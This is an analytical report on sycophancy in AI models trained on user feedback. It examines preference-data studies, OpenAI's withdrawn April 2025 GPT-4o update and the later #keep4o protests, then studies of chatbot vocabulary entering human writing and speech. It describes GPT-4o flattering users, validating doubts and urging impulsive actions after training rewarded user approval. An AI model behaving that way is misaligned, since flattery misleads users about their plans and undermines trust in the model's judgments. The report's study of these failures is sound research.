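The strength of the bias also depends on who is rating and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers picked the more helpful reply, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

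When raters preferred the more agreeable reply, the user was often right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A product's ratings could therefore shift towards flattery because its mix of raters had become more like Chatbot Arena's, even if no individual rater had changed.

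A static bias towards flagged conversations explains little of Claude's rising approval, because there are too few of them. In the most extreme case, where their share rose from zero to 10%, every one got a thumbs-up, and approval of all other conversations stayed at 75.7%, overall approval would have reached 78.1%. That accounts for 2.4 points of the 7.9-point rise. A general liking for agreement could explain more if Claude also became more agreeable in ordinary conversations, but better answers could too.

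A model's agreeableness isn't proof that its raters were biased, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After the models had learned from example replies, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. None of the three was a commercial assistant trained on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where the effect could be larger. Earlier models trained on preferences may also have written some of the example replies.

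### Do experienced users rate differently?

There is little direct evidence on whether long-term users judge replies differently from new ones. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their AI use, which the study's 2025 preprint describes as how often they used AI models and how many they used. Heavier and lighter users differed in some of their ratings overall, but the preference for endorsing replies did not vary significantly with AI use. This is mild evidence against the idea that experience makes people fonder of flattery or better at resisting it. But detecting a difference between groups in the size of an effect takes far more people than detecting the effect itself, and heavy users may have been different before they ever tried AI.

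Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested the effect of experience, though over only five conversations. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the assistant. A reliable assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

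Experience may therefore improve people's ratings only where they find out whether the assistant was right. A programmer learns within minutes that code doesn't run, but someone who takes advice about a friendship may never learn whether it was good. If so, users' ratings should become more accurate with experience for programming but stay much the same for personal advice. An analyst could check this by splitting ratings by topic as well as by how long each person has used the assistant.

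### Feedback inside conversations

Users also give feedback in what they type, and this covers many more people than the buttons do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, about 2% of conversations had a thumbs rating, whereas the researchers could estimate the sentiment of every message. But typed feedback leans towards complaints. About 0.2% of messages were extremely negative and about 0.03% were extremely positive. This makes sense, because praising an assistant achieves nothing, while telling it that its code doesn't work may get the code fixed.

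*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found the same imbalance in WildChat and in LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Negative feedback was common in later messages and positive feedback was rare. Longer conversations will therefore tend to contain more complaints, even if users are no harder to please. Positive feedback is also an imperfect measure of quality. Prompts whose replies drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, perhaps because some users were pleased that the chatbot had complied with an offensive request. The paper concludes that such feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

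### Asking the same people about the same replies

A fixed panel avoids most of these problems. Researchers recruit a group of users, ask them to judge a stored set of replies, and ask them the same questions about the same replies months later. A consistent shift in their answers is then much more likely to reflect a change in taste.

However, people are inconsistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of replies and judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The margin of error is at least 11 points either way, but if a third of a panel's answers changed after six months, that would not be evidence of drift. The researchers considered only the stronger preferences reliable enough for testing models.

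More concrete judgments may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and when they saw some pairs again in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. But similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than liking, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

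Random changes of mind mostly cancel out in an average, so a large panel can still detect drift. If 1,000 people each judge one pair of replies twice and 32% change their choice, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 5 percentage points, such as from 50% to 55% preferring the more agreeable reply. Some new users should judge the same replies at the second date, because a shift that also appears among them probably comes from outside the product, such as from news coverage of flattering chatbots.

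Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that users usually give them before they know how the advice turned out. A company could ask a random sample of users a week later whether a reply had helped. Sharma found that approval was low where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, which suggests that some users would change their ratings, though those conversations include only people who came back to say so. Delayed ratings also have their own selection problem, since people who have stopped using the assistant are the least likely to reply.

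Thumbs data are still plentiful and come from people with real problems to solve. A panel member judging a stranger's conversation has no stake in it, and may find flattery easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else. Thumbs data and panel judgments are most useful together. If thumbs-up for agreeable replies rose by 8 points over a year while a panel's judgments of stored replies stayed level, the rise probably came from changes in who was rating, in the conversations or in the model. If both rose, and the judgments of the panel members who used the assistant most changed the most, a change in users' tastes would be much more plausible.

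## Judging the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used assistant, because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake and employees later told reporters more. The episode is good evidence that feedback can make a model worse, but it is much harder to tell whether the people giving the feedback had changed.

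### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fortune (2025) described a user who told the model they felt like a "god" and a "prophet" and got an enthusiastic reply. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Experts told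 Fortune that small fixes might help but that fully addressing sycophancy would require bigger changes to how companies train models.

OpenAI had run its usual checks before the release. Offline tests, which measure a model's performance on prepared questions, generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the staff who try each model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched the model because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later said the decision to launch was wrong.

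OpenAI's two accounts differ in emphasis. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as something the company already used in training. Three days later, OpenAI called the thumbs signal an addition and suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, but it did not explain what was new.

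### How an added signal can tip the balance

OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new score can have this effect even if the primary signal stays the same, because each added score reduces the share that the others contribute to the total.

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café and asks for an opinion. One candidate reply points out that the expected sales won't cover the rent, and another calls the plan inspired. The numbers in this table are invented.

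| Score out of 10 | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 8 | 5 |
| Thumbs signal | 4 | 9 |
| Combined, with 25% of the weight on thumbs | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Combined, with 40% of the weight on thumbs | 6.4 | 6.6 |

With a quarter of the weight on thumbs, training still favours the frank reply, though by 1 point instead of 3. With 40%, it favours the flattering one. If $w$ is the weight on thumbs, the flattering reply wins when

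$$w\,(9-4) > (1-w)\,(8-5)$$

which means when $w$ is above 37.5%. The users' tastes are the same in every row. Even a lead of 0.2 points can matter, because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over a very large number of prompts.

This also shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose one team adds the thumbs signal with 25% of the weight, and another adds a different signal with 15%, whose scores for these two replies match the thumbs signal's. The frank reply still scores higher if only one signal is added, but together the signals have 40% of the weight and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI's second account fits this pattern, but the company has not published the real weights or compared the April model with one trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

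### Why the live test did not catch it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported how OpenAI had weighed its evidence in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

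The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed because it thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Staff set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the performance metrics outweighed the team's objections.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. If users like flattery and training rewards what they like, extra flattery will look like an improvement in a test of what they like. Choosing the most popular of several candidates then selects for still more flattery. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, likewise won more hearts in a live test while saying goodbye too often. The tone team's judgement was valuable because it did not depend on user approval, and OpenAI had it before the launch.

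User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima in February 2026. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an earlier Journal article, quotes someone who worked on the model calling the increase in engagement a "wow" bump.

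A reader's notes on that article, ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, add that pre-release versions that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, and that some staff warned early on that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Most of these claims come from unnamed insiders and give no numbers, but the reports agree with each other and with OpenAI's admission that users' approval decided the launch.

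After the rollback, ChatGPT users still had a fairly flattering model, though a less extreme one. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, partly because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG.

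### Bias, drift or second thoughts

A static bias in user feedback is enough to explain most of the episode. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the same. Giving that preference more weight would make a model more sycophantic. The timing also fits, since the behaviour worsened abruptly with one release and OpenAI reduced it by restoring the old model.

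Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who describes their own business plan has a personal stake in it, so they are not a neutral judge of a reply that criticizes it. If this is the cause, the bias would be strongest where users are most invested, but OpenAI has published no breakdown by topic that could test this.

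The evidence for **drift in use** is a remark in OpenAI's second account that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company "didn't see as much even a year ago". It gave no figure. In the data from Chatterji and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up a tiny share of consumer messages. But total messages grew so fast that even a constant share would have meant nearly six times as many personal messages within a year, so OpenAI could have been right about the amount even if the share hardly rose.

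The growth in people seeking personal advice made a sycophantic model more dangerous, because more people were taking its advice on serious matters. It probably contributed less to the sycophancy itself. Suppose users prefer the flattering reply 70% of the time in personal conversations and 52% of the time elsewhere. If personal conversations doubled from 5% to 10% of all ratings, the overall preference for flattery would rise only from 52.9% to 53.8%. The effect on training might be larger than the change in this average, because a reward model could learn the bias in personal conversations more accurately from more examples. OpenAI presented the growth as a reason to take more care and did not name it as a cause.

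The April version is also unlikely to have altered anyone's tastes, because it was public for only about four days. Any change in tastes that affected its training must have come earlier, perhaps from months of using versions that users' choices had already made more agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received many emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails show that some people were responding intensely before the April version existed, but not whether ChatGPT had made its users fonder of agreement.

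The third possibility is that people have **second thoughts**, liking a flattering reply when they get it but thinking less of it later. This is close to OpenAI's first explanation, that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's interactions evolve. It also fits the fading appeal of warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The April evidence doesn't show the same people changing their minds, because the users in the A/B test and those who complained online were probably mostly different people. People who post complaints are also unlikely to be typical users. A person in the test saw only praise for their own ideas, which might have seemed deserved, but after the release people could compare screenshots and see the model praising everyone. One user proposed a deliberately silly idea, a café serving soggy cereal, and the model replied that the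 idea "has potential". People value praise less when they can see that everybody gets it, and a private test would miss this effect even if it ran for months.

Return visits are a further problem for this explanation. HH also did well on them, even though coming back the next day is a less immediate response than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Perhaps the test was too short for people to tire of the flattery, or some people kept returning to a model whose advice was bad for them. Either way, a longer test would not have been enough if the company still treated more frequent use as success.

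Static bias is the best-supported explanation, and second thoughts may have added to the backlash. There is little evidence that drift in users' tastes caused the April failure, though slower drift across earlier updates remains possible. Ratings of the same replies over time could test for such drift, but OpenAI has not published any. It also hasn't published the length of the A/B test, the size of its effects, or sycophancy scores for HH, GG and their predecessors.

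Outside researchers cannot easily fill these gaps. According to Wu's study of later protests, discussed below, OpenAI never offered developers a fixed, dated version of the later GPT-4o. The most recent one is from November 2024, several months before the episode. Ibrahim and colleagues used that version in their three-week trial, so their results do not directly measure how the March or April model affected people.

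### The protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and had preferred its warmth and conversational style.

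There is no evidence that the same users rejected flattery in April and demanded it back in August, so the two reactions do not show that users changed their minds. Both groups were self-selected, and each was reacting to an unwelcome change. The people who complained in April were mainly objecting to the new version's excesses, which were less pronounced in the restored GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, all read by two researchers. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Many posters also objected to losing the choice of model, which Lai thinks was important in turning private disappointment into a protest about users' rights. Support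 for GPT-4o therefore wasn't simply support for flattery. A novelist who had spent months learning how to get good drafts from it, for example, would have had a reason to protest even if they found its compliments tiresome.

The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that they may not represent the many users who said nothing in public. People may also exaggerate grief or anger for an audience.

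In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts per account. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by theme and by the reasons they gave. Among posts with an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two categories. These percentages are shares of posts rather than people, so frequent posters have more influence on them.

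Wu describes the attachment as value that people formed through long-term use. That is plausible, but the posts cannot establish it because neither study measured how attached people were before they used GPT-4o. People who form strong attachments to chatbots may be the ones who stay with a model and defend it.

The amount of protest was also a poor guide to how many people were affected. Until August, GPT-4o was the default for hundreds of millions of users. By late January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Yet Wu found more posts around the February retirement than at any other time. Users who had adapted to newer models had little reason to post, while the remaining users were about to lose a model they had deliberately kept using.

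Even 0.1% of users is a lot of people. *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, in Sources, puts the number at roughly 800,000, based on more than 800 million weekly users. To Vima's article says it could be hundreds of thousands. The exact number depends on whether OpenAI was counting daily or weekly users, which it did not specify. By comparison, more than 20,000 people signed petitions, and the accounts in Wu's collection would be about one in 128,000 of the weekly users in the Sources estimate.

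The 0.1% figure also understates how many people might have chosen GPT-4o if it had been equally easy to use. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The protesters are clearly not representative of ChatGPT's users, but the usage figure isn't a reliable measure of how many users preferred GPT-4o either.

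OpenAI said publicly that it retired GPT-4o because most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and newer models now had the qualities people had asked for. According to To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users.

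### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first promised, in April 2025, to revise how it collected feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its second account, it committed more specifically to adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and treating behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. These changes directly address the main failure, because they allow a tester's doubts to outweigh users' approval.

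In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term. It did not say whether it had removed the thumbs signal, reduced its weight or corrected it for bias. It also did not define long-term usefulness, which could be measured by anything from delayed ratings of advice to a count of people still using ChatGPT.

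There is better evidence that the models became less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on a Hungarian technology site, gives OpenAI's figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The percentages depend on how well OpenAI's labels work for two models with different styles, but the fall is large and appears in both kinds of measurement. These figures measure replies, so they don't show whether users' taste for agreement changed.

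Commercial pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, according to Schechner and colleagues. They report that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of this approach. He could be right if the new sycophancy tests work, but his instruction makes it unlikely that OpenAI had stopped training on users' reactions.

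The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI said in its January 2026 announcement that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. An organized minority can therefore affect the next model without changing the average rating, if managers decide to listen to it.

Letting people choose a tone is a reasonable response to differing tastes, but it makes later feedback harder to interpret, because people who choose a warm style will tend to rate warm replies well. If OpenAI pooled their ratings with everyone else's, it could mistake the effect of this choice for users growing fonder of warmth. Comparing ratings within each setting would help, although the people using each setting will also change over time.

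Reward signals were still having unintended effects in 2026. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins partly to a reward signal that favoured such words. It removed the signal, filtered the training data and published a chart of how often the creatures appeared in real use over time. It never released a similar record for sycophancy in GPT-4o. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

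## Detecting assistant-like wording in people's own writing and speech

OpenAI's goblins were easy to trace because the words came straight from its models. It is much harder to tell whether words that a model uses often have entered people's own language. If "delve" appears in twice as many scientific abstracts as before, scientists may have started using the word themselves, or their own language may be unchanged and they may have pasted in sentences that ChatGPT wrote.

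It is easy to confuse people picking up a chatbot's wording with people publishing text a chatbot wrote. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center published a study of how much of the internet people write with AI. One result was a sharp rise in certain words on the web. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) presented that rise as a sign that ChatGPT is starting to influence how humans communicate. But the same rise would appear if people communicated exactly as before and let a chatbot write more of their web pages.

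Light AI editing can also be mistaken for a change in how a person writes. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites evidence that even asking for only grammar fixes can make a text more formal and remove much of its first-person wording. Someone who runs every email through such a check would seem to have changed their style, even if they still draft and talk as they always did.

Unscripted speech avoids much of this problem, because speakers can't paste an assistant's text into a live conversation. Researchers can also have people write without an assistant after a period of using one. In both cases, it helps to track words with similar meanings. If podcast guests say "delve" more often but not "explore" or "examine", the reason is probably not a shift towards talking about research.

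### Excess words in scientific papers

The usual method starts with words that models use more than people do. One way to find them is to have a model polish texts written before ChatGPT and count which words become more common. Researchers then estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT and treat any use above that estimate as excess.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this to about 1.2 million biomedical papers. They used 379 style words, such as "these", "potential" and "delves", which had become unusually common in abstracts by 2024 and could appear in a paper on any subject. For each word, they:

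1. calculated the share of papers that contained it at least once
2. fitted a straight line to that share for 2018 to 2022
3. extended the line to the end of 2025
4. subtracted the line from the share they observed.

"These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025. The earlier trend predicted 33%, so the excess is 17 percentage points. This understates how many abstracts had AI help, because some of them would have contained "these" anyway. If $\beta$ is the share of abstracts with AI help, the observed share $q$ is

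$$q=(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}}+\beta\,p_{\text{AI}}$$

where $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{AI}}$ are the shares of unaided and AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word. Nobody knows $p_{\text{AI}}$, but it can't exceed 100%, so

$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}=\frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.25$$

At least a quarter of the abstracts therefore had AI help. The estimate improves if researchers count papers that contain any word from a well-chosen set, because nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one. Using this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025 had AI help. A paper counts even if AI rewrote only one paragraph, so this doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text.

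For 2024, studies that used only the simple gap estimated 12–16%, while the refined method gives 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers. Comparing an old estimate for 2024 with a new one for 2025 would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth.

For a study of people, the method has a more basic limitation. It can't test whether people's own language has changed, because it assumes that unaided writing stayed on its old trend. Suppose scientists had started using "these" more often from reading AI text, so that 40% of unaided abstracts contained the word instead of 33%. The observed share would still be 50%, but the lower limit on the share of abstracts written with AI help would fall from 25% to 17%.

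Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this but think that changes in people's vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effects of direct editing. They are probably right. Their estimates roughly match surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. Signs of AI were also about twice as common in 255-word passages from Discussion sections (68%) as in those from Methods sections (32%). Scientists who had absorbed new vocabulary would presumably use it in both, although words like "invaluable" are less likely to fit in a Methods section.

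*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) warns that a change in who is writing can also affect how often certain words appear. In the biomedical papers, AI help in 2025 was more common in countries where most people are not native English speakers (72%) than in mainly English-speaking ones (37%). Before 2023, papers from the first group used the marker words far less, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally. This doesn't show that researchers in the two groups now talk more alike.

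### AI-associated words in unscripted speech

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for the same kind of vocabulary in 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings.

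Anderson and colleagues found that these words became about 23% more common by weighted average, while synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly. Six became less common, including "realm" and "crucial", which models are known for overusing. The researchers reasonably describe the change as moderate and selective.

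The rise looks smaller still when every occurrence counts equally, because their average limits the influence of common words. Counted this way, the 20 words together went from 214 to 223 per million words, a rise of about 4%. Without "align", which the researchers suspect rose because people were discussing AI alignment, the rise is about 1%. "Surpass" had the largest percentage rise, but it went from only about 15 uses to 41, and many of them could come from podcast guests debating whether AI will surpass humans.

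The mix of speakers changed as well. The team balanced the number of episodes but not their length, so the share of words from Lex Fridman's podcast rose from 21% to 31%. Guests also differ between episodes, and a few talkative ones can considerably change the count for a rare word even if nobody has changed how they speak.

Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Many words that models overuse were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have learned a trend from people and then amplified it. Testing this requires an estimate of how common the words would have become without ChatGPT, which a simple before-and-after comparison doesn't provide.

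### The large podcast study

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tries to supply that estimate. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. To exclude scripted speech, the team kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute sample. They then removed episodes that sounded rehearsed, using an audio classifier that was right about 90% of the time in tests.

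The team scored words by having GPT models polish older human texts and comparing the two versions. "Delve" came out on top. They then used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for each AI-favoured word from a weighted mix of other words. For "delve", they:

1. removed its 20 closest words in meaning, because people who switch to "delve" may use those less
2. kept only words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid
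3. picked the 100 whose monthly use had most resembled that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT
4. weighted these words so that their combined trend matched the trend for "delve" as closely as possible
5. compared "delve" with the weighted mix after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

The gap measures ChatGPT's effect only under three assumptions. The first, that people did not change their speech in anticipation of the release, is easy to accept. The second is that the mix of comparison words tracks "delve" well enough before the release to predict how often people would have used it afterwards without ChatGPT. Six years of matching data make this plausible, at least for the first year or two. The third, that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, is the hardest to accept. Yakura and colleagues cannot guarantee it, but they point out that a gap between favoured and neutral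 words would still reflect the model's preferences.

The table gives the share of episodes containing "delve", relative to the synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

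The 95% confidence interval for science and technology is 22% to 63%. The team ran the same analysis on 100 comparison words, and none rose as much as "delve". By chance alone, "delve" would rank first about 1 time in 101. Anderson and colleagues found a similar rise for the word (47%), but they had only about 31 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance.

The rise extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 accelerated after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly slowed. At the average acceleration, these words would be used about 11% more than expected after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak about 50% above the baseline, but that figure uses only each word's highest point, so the 11% better describes the usual change. When they repeated the analysis with false release dates, early enough that the 18-month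 follow-up ended before the real release, the same words showed no acceleration. This is strong evidence against a trend that was already under way.

The study is good evidence that ChatGPT changed some of the words people say in science and technology podcasts, but weaker evidence of how much their speech changed. An episode counts if anyone says "delve" once, even as a joke about how ChatGPT writes. The study also didn't follow the same speakers over time, so the rise may partly reflect new podcasters who speak more formally than earlier ones. It didn't depend on a few channels, since removing those that used "delve" most made almost no difference.

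### When people notice an AI word

The later fall in "delve" is as informative as the rise, because people can learn to avoid a word that makes them sound like a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues report that the word's rate in biomedical abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes earlier work in which several such words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew that models used them often, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising.

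OpenAI was changing its models over the same period. When GPT-3.5 polished abstracts, the odds that one contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-4o, released in May 2024, they rose 40-fold, and with GPT-5 they fell below the odds for the original texts. The early drop in "delve" in papers probably came mostly from authors removing the word, because the models of the time still added it often. Later drops could come from the changes in the models alone.

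GPT-5 cannot directly explain why podcasters say "delve" less. If they had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, their use of it should have gradually returned to normal. Instead it fell below the synthetic control, which suggests deliberate avoidance. But the control was by then projecting more than three years ahead, and the 35% fall in the sample from all categories has a confidence interval from 7% to 57%, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

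Searching for changed users with a fixed list of AI words can be misleading. A list from 2023 would show people moving away from AI language by 2026, even if they were adopting words that newer models often use.

### Minutes after a conversation

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's word choice. The 496 participants played 12 rounds of a game in which a GPT-4o chatbot described a picture and they had to pick it out of six. The researchers randomly assigned which word the chatbot used from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After each round, participants described the correct picture aloud.

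Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. The estimated effect, calculated from unrounded figures, is 36 percentage points. At the end, participants chose which of the two words they preferred for each of nine pictures, and they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Because the chatbot's words were randomly assigned, this would be about 50% if the chatbot had no influence. Only 15 people said they had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

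Random assignment makes the cause clear, but the effect may not last. The researchers measured it minutes after the conversation, in the same session. They interpret the effect as entrenchment, meaning that repeated exposure has made a word easier to retrieve from long-term memory. Short-lived priming would produce the same result, and only a test days later could distinguish the two.

The task also gave people a reason to keep the chatbot's words. Their descriptions were supposedly for a future player of the same game, so it made sense to reuse terms that had already worked. This objection applies less to the final choices, where the effect was only 13 points. The effect is also not specific to AI. The researchers note that it is about as large in conversations between people.

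### Writing after the assistant is gone

The best test of a lasting effect on writing is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. They randomly assigned which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students used it. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without any help.

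In the first session, access to AI added 22.2 percentage points to the share of text that a detector flagged as machine-written, from a baseline of 6.6%. A week later the difference was 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Essays in the AI group were no more alike than the other essays in either session.

So one session with an assistant did not leave students writing like it. But the test is weak evidence about the effects of months of use, and someone who had picked up only a few new words would probably not trigger a detector. The AI group's writing did change in another way. Graders gave the group higher marks for style and clarity in the unaided essay, which Contractor and Reyes attribute to students having learned more about the topic.

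An older and smaller experiment points the other way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days, then tested everyone without it. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar answers, the groups started level and moved apart:

| Listing unusual uses for an object | ChatGPT group | Other group |
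|---|---|---|
| Before anyone used ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Range over five days of use | 0.45–0.59 | 0.30–0.48 |
| Day 7, without ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Day 30, without ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.33 |

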